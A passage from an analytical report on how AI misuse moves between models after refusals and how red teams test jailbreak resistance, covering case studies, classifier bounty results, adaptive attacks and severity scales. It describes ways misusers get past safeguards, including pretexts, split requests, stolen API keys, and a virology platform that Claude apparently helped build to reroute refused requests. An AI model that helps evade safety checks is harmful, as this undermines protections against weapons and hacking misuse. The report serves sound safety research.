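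People may have done the planning by hand, or another model may have helped. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with locally run Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm either claim. One account posted matching cartoons and labelled four of the five as AI-generated. OpenAI does not believe its models made them.

The campaign seems to have achieved little. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The refusal probably doesn't explain this, because an operation with few followers would have struggled even with ChatGPT's help. In a separate Russian operation, one prompt produced seven tweets, of which OpenAI found six online. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, apparently because the first came from an account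 with over 600,000 followers and the second from one with 827.

### The virology platform

In the chikungunya case, a misuser automated the switch to another model. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange associated with a request involving a grant application. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic then investigated the virology platform that would normally have carried the request.

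The platform's developers knew that refusals bothered their customers, so they built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

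The developers then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. They also added an automatic test that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the job as reducing excessive refusals, which honest users also often complain about.

The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. The results described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, whereas the grant application was about enhancing it. Anthropic concluded from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

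Anthropic's block kept Claude from helping to write the original application. But how much the block achieved depends on how much help the researchers got from the other models, which is unclear. The rerouting also made the investigators' job harder, because it kept the most revealing requests out of Anthropic's logs. The competitor might see those requests, but not the editing that Claude was still doing.

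### The influenza researcher

The bird flu researcher who connected through a rented US server kept using Claude, but only models in Anthropic's weakest class. The researcher used Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then moved to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the use of weaker models to the biology classifiers on its stronger ones, which block such work.

Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. It had put lighter safeguards on its 2025 models because tests showed that they were far from being able to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biology. If those tests were right, confining the researcher to weak models greatly reduced the risk from Claude, even though it didn't block them completely.

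Calling this work "clerical" may slightly understate it, because the researcher's thousands of messages also covered interpreting experiments and deciding which to prioritise. Anthropic does not describe any failed attempts to use a stronger Claude model, and it could not have seen whether the researcher also used another company's model. The research group probably also had physical samples of the virus, so weaker AI help would not have stopped its work.

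Classifiers push people to weaker models only in the areas the classifiers cover. For example, the customer who wrote the orthopoxvirus grant application could use Opus 5, a much stronger model.

### Zhipu gives up on Fable

The clearest evidence that strong safeguards can make a misuser leave comes from Anthropic's accusations against Zhipu. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers turned public data on software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, then collected other models' solutions.

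Zhipu first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. According to Anthropic, Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They copied mainly from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade its answers.

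Anthropic reports the employees' own reason for changing models, which investigators usually have to guess. Fable's safeguards protected it but also shifted the copying to a competitor. How much the safeguards limited Zhipu depends on how much worse the other model was at hacking, which Anthropic does not report.

Anthropic found in its own research on copying that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if those answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning skills carry over. Blocking questions about hacking may therefore protect less than it seems to if someone copying the model can still collect its answers about ordinary programming.

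### Why are there no other Fable or Mythos cases?

Apart from one copying campaign, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Strong safeguards are one possible explanation, and Zhipu's retreat supports it. Lack of interest is less likely, at least among the most ambitious criminals, because GTG-50020, who attacked about thirty AI companies, was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model.

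Mythos may be absent largely because the general public cannot use Mythos 5 or its preview version. Fable is also absent, even though it is generally available, but Fable 5 launched partway through the period the report covers, so some of the misusers had started work before they could use it.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, I use the report's case studies, of which there are about three dozen besides the copying campaigns. I assume that each involved one model and that misusers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else.

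| Fable's share of Claude use over the period | Chance that none of 36 cases involved Fable |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 2% |

Fable's absence from the cases would need an explanation if its share was large, but a small share could account for it even if Fable's safeguards were no better than those on other models. Many misusers worked for weeks and used several models, so a complete absence would be somewhat more surprising than these figures suggest.

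Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. Stronger classifiers should make misuse on Fable easier to notice, but anyone able to get past them may also be good at hiding. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to compare attempted and successful misuse on Fable and Opus over the same months, adjusted for how much people used each model. Zhipu's behaviour is better evidence that the safeguards work than the absence of cases is.

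### Unrestricted models, real and advertised

A developer's logs usually end when a misuser switches to another company's model, but logs on the misuser's own computer may cover several models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses such logs, which Biasini and colleagues at the security company Cisco Talos collected from threat actors' machines running AI programming tools, including Claude Code and Gemini.

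Safeguards reportedly had little effect on any of the platforms. Users usually said they had permission, and the model complied. One user switched from a model that refused to an "uncensored" version, which completed the task without objection. In another case, a model objected to a user running attacks that flood websites with traffic, but the attack tools already existed by then.

This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on AI developers' accounts. It may overrepresent careless people, since it covers those who left their logs where a security company could find them. But the finding is more worrying because even careless people got past the safeguards.

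Underground sellers offer "unrestricted" AI to people who don't want to set up a model themselves. Some of these products are commercial models under another name. In February 2026, Google described a toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. It actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it, although its customers may have thought Google couldn't monitor them.

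Google found that threat actors struggle to build their own models and rely on mature ones instead. Demand for stolen access suggests the same preference. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes buyers in underground markets seeking stolen credentials for AI models, and victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Criminals would have less reason to steal this access if free open-weight models served them equally well. But stolen keys also give criminals free computing and help hide their identity, so the demand doesn't reflect the models' quality alone.

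Hackers have already used open-weight models in real attacks. In June 2025, Google found the Russian state-backed group APT28 using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands that collected documents and system information from the victim's computer. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

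PROMPTSTEAL reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, instead of running it on the victim's computer. It probably used stolen credentials. Hugging Face could revoke those, but the group could then run the model on its own servers. Google does not report that another model had refused the group first. The requests resembled ordinary system administration, so a model with stronger safeguards might have answered them too.

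People also combine models for reasons unrelated to refusals. In October 2025, OpenAI described an operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The Chinese researcher behind GTG-17002 used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, then connected the software to a model on an internal network. The researcher may have done this to avoid safeguards, or to keep military data private. Assuming that everyone who uses two models switched because of a refusal would exaggerate how often refusals cause people to switch.

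### How much does a refusal prevent?

Displacement can support the conclusion that a single company's safeguards are futile, because misusers will get what they want from somebody else. It can also support the opposite conclusion, that safeguards still reduce harm because the alternatives are worse, slower or more expensive.

Suppose a model refuses 100 misusers. Twenty give up, 50 move to a model that is 40% as useful to them, and 30 find one that is just as good. The refusals have halved the total help the misusers get. The company that refused them sees all 100 attempts fail, so its own records make the safeguards look twice as effective as they are. If all 100 had found an equally good model, the refusals would have achieved almost nothing.

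Whether a weaker model is a useful alternative depends on the task and the misuser's skill. A weaker model may be adequate for writing a phishing email, so refusing to write one probably prevents little. But a weaker model may be useless for a difficult scientific problem that only the best models can solve. Biasini and colleagues found that skilled people got far more out of AI than novices, who could build malicious tools but struggled to improve them. A novice who has to switch to a weaker model may be unable to correct its mistakes, while an expert may only lose time.

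Switching models can also be very easy. The account pools that Google described in May 2026 already included three companies' models, and the virology platform's customers did not have to do anything when it rerouted their requests. When people can switch this easily, the protection that everyone's safeguards provide depends largely on the most permissive model that can do the job.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so safeguards can still temporarily deny misusers the abilities that only the newest hosted models have. If the lag were six months, an ability that first appeared in a hosted model in January would be available to download in about July. Software companies could use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools, but six months is very little time to develop a vaccine.

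The lag on general tests may also differ from the lag on a particular kind of misuse. An open-weight model could be far behind hosted models at planning experiments but almost level with them at writing malware. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers to run. Covert copying of hosted models could shorten the lag.

For abilities that open-weight models already have, stricter refusals on hosted models mainly inconvenience misusers, and the lag between open-weight and hosted models offers no protection. Anthropic could retire Sonnet 4 and make the influenza researcher move to another model, but no developer can retire a model that people have already downloaded.

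## What do red teams test, what have they found, and what do they leave out?

How much misuse a refusal prevents also depends on how easily people can get past it. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers try to measure this by attacking the models.

### How a jailbreak study works

Researchers start with a set of requests that the model should refuse, such as detailed questions about making a chemical weapon. An attacker, either a person or a program, tries to get the model to answer them within a limit on time, attempts or computing power. A judge then decides which answers count as successes. The success rate is the share of requests, or sometimes of attempts, that succeed.

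Most attacks belong to a few broad families. Role-play attacks present the request as part of a fiction, and multi-turn attacks work up to it over a conversation. Disguised-text attacks change how the request is written so that safeguards don't recognise it. In an automated search, a program tries many variations and builds on the ones that come closest to working.

Red-team results depend as much on the testers' access as on their methods. An ordinary user sees only the model's reply, but testers often see far more. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6, the model before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI showed it the exact wording of the safety policy, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. This "grey-box" access, as testers call it, helps them find weaknesses quickly, so an outsider would probably need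 longer to find the same ones.

The success rate depends on how the judge defines a harmful answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an AI model compared each answer with a list of topics that a full answer would cover. To count as harmful, an answer had to cover a minimum number of them, and the judge also considered its technical depth and whether it offered concrete steps. Raising that minimum would lower the success rate without strengthening the safeguards. Automated judges also make mistakes. OpenAI attributed some of the failures it recorded for an older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, to the grader.

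Definitions matter most for universal jailbreaks. A technique that gets full answers to six out of eight forbidden questions is universal if the definition requires most of the questions, but not if it requires all of them. A developer who uses the stricter definition can truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, despite the technique's 75% success rate.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

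Anthropic has had human red teams test several versions of its classifiers at length, mostly with questions about chemical, biological or similar weapons.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty on a prototype, reported in January 2025 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours, ten questions | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, eight questions | Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
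| Tests of the successor system, reported in January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours, eight questions | No attack got full answers to all eight |

The prototype in the first row refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a usable version. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the new version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but needed 23.7% more computing power.

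In a public challenge, participants beat a system of this kind within a week. The 4.4% figure was a poor predictor of this because it was an average over thousands of prompts, and an attacker needs only one method that works. The challenge paid prizes, which attracted people more skilled and persistent than a typical misuser.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Its two-stage design uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier the researchers started from. Testers recruited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne attacked versions of it, as did the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI.

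This is an improvement, since earlier systems could be made stronger only by making them less useful and more expensive. But the test was less than half as long as the public challenge, and the main result doesn't rule out an attack that got full answers to several of the eight questions. The result is good evidence that a complete jailbreak was hard to find, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

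### How long do experts need?

Because red teams usually get past safeguards eventually, UK AISI often reports how long it took. In December 2025, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system UK AISI had tested was still vulnerable.

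Those figures are now out of date, and they applied only to certain kinds of request. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, explained in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that companies had focused on protecting against some kinds of misuse. For other requests, the team could jailbreak the models in about ten minutes. Davies also said that companies differed widely, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. A model can therefore look robust in its developer's safety document while users post offensive output from it the same day.

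The institute's 2026 results suggest that experts still needed hours to jailbreak a model, at least for hacking. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (Digital Watch) describes what is probably the same result, a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

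The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI fixed what the institute found each time. OpenAI acknowledges that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. The company worked to block each of them before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Safeguards can get stronger and still take about as long to beat, so this evidence doesn't show that they stopped improving. The 40-fold increase involved different requests, and the testers in 2026 had more practice and a detailed view of the safeguards they were attacking. Attackers' tools have also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

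Expert hours also measure the time needed to find a jailbreak rather than to use it. If a team spends six hours finding a method and then shares it with 1,000 people, that averages about 22 seconds of work per user. The figure is therefore most reassuring when the developer notices a new jailbreak and blocks it before it spreads.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Much of the published evidence comes from fixed tests, which run the same prompts against different models. These tests are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare. In its fixed test of the GPT-6 models, OpenAI used prompts that AI attackers had written to jailbreak its older models. It ran this test, like its other jailbreak benchmarks, without the production classifiers.

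| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores low in this table partly because the attackers chose prompts that had worked on models like it. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected for this reason. The increase from 10.3% to 98.2% therefore overstates how much safer Astra is against an attacker who starts from scratch.

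The newer model may also have learned to recognise a particular attacker's style. To test for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to train Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so it must have refused at least about 83% of those from the unfamiliar attacker, even if it refused all the others. The training therefore did carry over to new attacks, though the refusal rate for them may be lower than 91.5%.

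Fixed tests also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. When OpenAI adapted an academic jailbreak test for GPT-5.2 in late 2025, it had to remove the questions that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Otherwise, nearly every model would have scored close to 100%.

An adaptive attacker changes approach after each failure. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

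A score against one known technique needs the same caution. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and CyberScoop noted that the company's red teams had found no known universal jailbreak, but the company did not say whether they had found partial ones. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model returned with an added classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. The repair was effective, but that figure measures only how well Anthropic blocked a technique that was already known.

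OpenAI also runs adaptive tests, including one in which AI attackers read Astra's replies and adjust their strategy over many turns. If the attackers get *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This scoring is closer to real misuse, where a person can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. OpenAI found that Astra did better than its predecessors, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in its training.

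OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically, and for GPT-5.6 it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips (GPUs). With the best attack it found, the model initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were running. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none with the same attack. But the UK institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of their own tests, so this result doesn't show that the safeguards could withstand other attacks.

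OpenAI reported using about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its search for jailbreaks of Astra. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour broadly and leave the model capable of carrying it out.

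Those criteria focus effort on the most dangerous attacks, but they exclude jailbreaks that get a model to help with only one useful step. The jailbreak results for Astra also don't include a round of testing by the UK institute, which had done better than automated search against GPT-5.6. This makes the two models' results hard to compare.

Results also depend on who writes the list of forbidden requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, drew up its own list and tested Astra with safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. OpenAI may deliberately permit some of the 17% that the system did not refuse, so a success rate can reflect a disagreement about policy as well as a failure to enforce it.

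### Is the forbidden answer any use?

A model can comply with a forbidden request and still give a vague, wrong or incomplete answer. In *StrongREJECT* (2024), Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed that many studies had counted such answers as successes, which made weak jailbreaks look powerful. Their scoring method gave credit only if the model did not refuse and its answer was specific and convincing. They also found that some jailbreaks made models less capable in general.

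Because it is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work, *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Kristina Nikolić and colleagues, tested jailbreaks more safely on ordinary questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. The researchers trained models to refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals to mathematics, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 92%. They called this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

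The best recent jailbreaks don't seem to make models much less capable. If they did, a high success rate would be less alarming. OpenAI ran its strongest automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 with blocking turned off, and the model solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. The UK institute's jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. Most of the attacks in the 2025 study were older and aimed at weaker models, so its largest figures are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can get from a current model.

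Developers and jailbreakers sometimes disagree about whether an answer is harmful. A researcher published what appeared to be dangerous output from Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got dangerous content past its safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can often check whether information is already public.

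To make these disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily somebody could find or obtain it

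The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, its level is zero regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because ordinary scanners already detect it.

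This is a better measure than a bare success rate because it accounts for what the attacker gains. Safety claims based on it are also narrower than they may sound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that does not rule out jailbreaks at level 3, which is rated high on the scale. Security researchers can now submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable through a HackerOne programme, so some evidence will continue to arrive after each launch.

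Anthropic has also made Fable's classifiers more cautious than those on its earlier models. To avoid missing dangerous requests, they block many that are probably harmless. Anthropic's June 2026 launch post said that Fable 5's safeguards are triggered in under 5% of sessions. That is a much larger burden on honest users than the January system's 0.05% refusal rate, although the two figures measure different things and Fable's safeguards cover much more of cybersecurity.

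### What frameworks ask developers to test

Developers' safety frameworks largely determine where red teams focus. These frameworks set out the severe risks that developers track and the safeguards those risks require. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is meant to address severe risks from the most powerful models. The company's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation. It also included exploratory work on models that act against their users' intentions.

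The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, also focuses on attacks on the model rather than attacks on its access safeguards. It asks for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, and its examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and retraining the model.

METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework that draws on the Code. It includes sections on how well safeguards work, independent external assessors and post-release monitoring. A later version names four main risk categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Evidence about returning users and stolen accounts would fit most naturally in the section on post-release monitoring, but monitoring for these problems does not test whether a safeguard can stop them.

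A focus on severe risks makes sense, because a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill far more people than one that helps with a romance scam. But it means the most intensive tests leave out much of what appears in misuse reports. Anthropic excludes fraud, scams and social engineering from the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve malware or another cybersecurity element. The severity scale is only for cybersecurity jailbreaks, so it doesn't cover a method of getting Claude to run a fake dating service.

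System cards cover more kinds of misuse. OpenAI tests how Astra handles requests to commit fraud when it can act as an agent. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it had updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changes in how people misuse models. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has a section on malicious influence campaigns, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These tests are closer to everyday misuse, but they generally measure how the model behaves, not whether the whole system would stop a particular person.

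### Do any tests cover pretexts, split work, new accounts or stolen keys?

Red-team tests cover pretexts best, because role-play and false explanations have always been part of jailbreaking. An adaptive attacker that keeps changing its story during a conversation also resembles the hacker who argued with Claude for 40 minutes in the Mexican case. But the usual test relies on requests that the model should refuse no matter who asks.

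xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused only requests with a clear intent to cause harm, and that it answered practically none of the harmful requests in the company's basic refusal test. A misuser with a convincing pretext hides that intent. A developer could therefore have a nearly perfect refusal rate on openly harmful requests and still know very little about how its model responds to someone posing as a penetration tester.

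Fable 5's rules make part of this easier to test. Its classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, bug-bounty work and exploit development for all users, because Anthropic doesn't yet have a good way to limit such work to people it knows are legitimate. If the model answers one of these requests, the safeguard has failed whether or not the user's story is true. For less risky work that Fable often allows, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, whether the story is true may still matter. Measuring that would require pairs of identical requests from honest and dishonest users, along with whatever the provider knows about each user.

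OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes work split across sessions, repeated attempts and compromised trusted accounts. The company has also published a test of its system for combining signals from separate conversations, using difficult cases about self-harm and violence in which no single message usually reveals the danger. Astra did better than its predecessor. This test is a counterexample to the claim that developers test only single conversations, but OpenAI gives no equivalent result for a hacking project spread over several sessions. The academic benchmarks on task splitting fill some of this gap, though they test research systems rather than the safeguards that providers run.

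OpenAI also used real misuse to test the monitors on GPT-5.6. The test included conversations that its investigators had found and wanted the system to catch, along with difficult cases from ordinary traffic and some synthetic ones. The monitors flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The investigators' cases make this test more realistic than one built only from invented prompts, but OpenAI did not report a separate score for them, so a monitor could do badly on those cases and still have a good average.

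The published results contain almost nothing on banned users who open new accounts. OpenAI describes its penalties for risky accounts but does not report how many returning banned users it recognises, or how long that takes. Companies may well test this privately, and OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards because some details would help attackers. Publishing the share of returning users it recognises would reveal much less than describing how it recognises them.

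The most informative figures on stolen access come from a test that OpenAI ran for another reason, to find out whether Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access for people who defend computer systems, let them do their jobs. On tasks that involved writing a small exploit to prove a flaw was real, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% with ordinary access to 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks of the kind a company might commission against itself, it rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

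Those figures also indicate what a thief could do with a trusted member's account, without needing a jailbreak. Monitoring would still apply, and the programme does not permit everything. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests. OpenAI sensibly requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use it, but it has published no test of how often intruders can get past that security or how quickly the company would notice them.

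## Where do real misuse and red-team jailbreaks agree, and why do they differ?

A red team succeeds when it gets a full answer to a forbidden question, but a threat actor who gets the same answer may still have to break into a network, deceive a victim or build a device. The table compares typical cases, and every row has exceptions.

| | Real misuse | Red-team jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Money, secrets, influence or a working weapon | Finding weaknesses so that the developer can fix them |
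| Unit of attack | A campaign | An answer, or a set of answers |
| Time | Days to months, mostly spent on the harmful work itself | Minutes to thousands of hours, mostly spent on getting past safeguards |
| Cost of failure | A lost account, exposure or occasionally a lawsuit | Another attempt |
| Identity | Hidden, false or stolen | Usually known to the developer |
| Safeguard evaded | Refusals, classifiers, sign-up checks and bans | Refusals and classifiers |
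| Measure of success | Whether the attack, fraud or product works | The share of forbidden requests answered, or the hours needed |

Six hours is a long time for an expert to spend looking for a jailbreak, but short compared with a month-long hacking campaign. A threat actor who expected the jailbreak to keep working could easily spend that time. Expert hours are therefore a better guide to how much work a jailbreak takes than to whether that work would deter anyone.

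A campaign's success rate can't be inferred directly from the success rate for single answers. Suppose a campaign needs 20 useful answers, and each attempt to get one has an independent 90% chance of success. With one try per answer, the chance of getting all 20 is about 12%. With up to three tries per answer, it rises to about 98%. A misuser who keeps retrying with a mediocre method may therefore do better than one who has a good method but gives up quickly.

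### What both groups do

Threat actors and red teams both use false framing. Threat actors claim to be contestants or security testers, while red teams invent stories and roles. Both groups keep trying after a refusal, because another attempt takes little effort. They also spread requests over several turns, so that each step looks like a natural continuation of the last.

These methods all exploit ambiguous text. In a red-team test, the ambiguity is often artificial, because the model should usually refuse the request whatever story comes with it. A threat actor's request is more often truly ambiguous. For example, breaking into a network is legal with the owner's permission and usually criminal without it.

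Some laboratory work should carry over to real misuse because of this overlap. For example, a model that tracks where a conversation is heading should be harder for either group to mislead. But the overlap doesn't show that criminals get their methods from research papers, since people who talk to the same models may find the same weaknesses independently.

Some criminals also buy access to a jailbroken model instead of jailbreaking one themselves. Google found underground services that secretly ran on commercial models. Customers of such a service could send simple requests and never see a refusal, even if the seller had worked hard on the jailbreak.

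### Testing the explanations

Misusers need results that work, not just a forbidden sentence, which explains why they and red-teamers measure success differently. That need would put misusers off jailbreaks only if jailbreaks made the answers worse. Older ones often did, but OpenAI's strongest automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 left the model's hacking ability almost intact, so the need for working results doesn't explain why elaborate jailbreaks are so rare in misuse reports.

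Dual use is a better explanation. Google found that threat actors most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do, and fixing a bug doesn't require a jailbreak. Even heavy use can look legitimate. The North Korean hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Security teams do similar work to decide which flaws to repair first.

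If dual use is the main reason, misusers should use evasion mostly when their requests are openly malicious. The Iranian spyware developer fits this pattern, since Claude refused most of the open requests but did less well when requests were split into fragments. But AI companies' logs probably make misuse look more ordinary than it is, because some misusers take their most revealing requests to another company's model.

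Simple tactics may also be enough. Suppose rewording a refused request takes 20 minutes, while finding a universal jailbreak takes six hours but prevents all later refusals. The jailbreak saves time only after 18 refused requests, and only if the provider doesn't block it first. Many misusers will never have that many requests refused. Someone who needs thousands of forbidden answers soon will, so elaborate jailbreaks should be most common in highly repetitive work.

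*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, 2025) analysed more than 2 million real conversations from jailbreaking communities and general-purpose chatbots, and concluded that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become. This is some evidence that most people use simple methods. But a sophisticated attack can also produce simple text, since a program could test thousands of prompts and settle on a short one. Many people in jailbreaking communities are also probably hobbyists, who have less at stake than a spy or an extortionist.

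Lack of skill is a weaker explanation, at least for the most capable groups. According to Anthropic, the Russian espionage group that targeted hotel guests used AI agents to test its malware against security products and modify it until it went undetected. Red teams use the same kind of automated trial and error to find jailbreaks. The group evidently had the skill to run such a search, but the one Anthropic describes was aimed at the victims' defences, which may have been the bigger obstacle.

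Red teams also face no risk of a ban. If that explains their persistence, misusers whose accounts are easy to replace should behave more like red teams. Some do, including the Iranian developer, who used free accounts and kept sending openly malicious requests that someone with a valuable account might have avoided. But people with many accounts often have more money and more work to do, and either could also make them more persistent. The public cases don't show which of these causes is responsible.

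The last explanation is that the two groups work on different subjects, but the gap remains when the subject is the same. The most intensive red-team tests focus on catastrophic risks, especially biological weapons, while misuse reports mostly describe hacking, fraud and influence operations. Yet within hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, while the hackers in misuse reports mostly relied on pretexts, task splitting and stolen access.

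The difference between real misuse and red-team jailbreaks remains in biology too. The researchers in Anthropic's biology cases used relays, weaker models and competitors' models, and Anthropic describes no universal jailbreak in these cases. But most of these researchers were working scientists with dual-use projects, so they are a poor guide to how a would-be bioterrorist, the person red teams have in mind, would act. Differences in subject do explain why red teams say so little about romance scams and fake news sites.

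Dual use and low-effort tactics are the best supported of these explanations, and they reinforce each other. Someone whose requests mostly look ordinary gets few refusals, and so has little reason to put effort into a jailbreak.

### An earlier version of the argument

Security researchers had a similar debate about older machine-learning systems, such as malware and phishing detectors. Many academic attacks on these systems use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. An attacker can use the gradient to find a change that makes the model classify a malicious file as safe. Calculating the gradient directly requires access to the internals of the model or of a similar one.

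In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that academic research had drifted away from practice. The team included academics and people from Meta and the security company Norton. They wrote that real attackers use simple tactics to defeat machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the academic attacks.

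Later work has mostly refined this argument. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues pointed out that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. Jailbreak tests that leave out accounts and bans also test the model in isolation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applied the argument to systems that watch a network for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and aren't supposed to be able to query it. Citing Apruzzese and colleagues, the paper says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients to evade one.

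A partial reply is that attackers don't need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that they could use trial and error instead.

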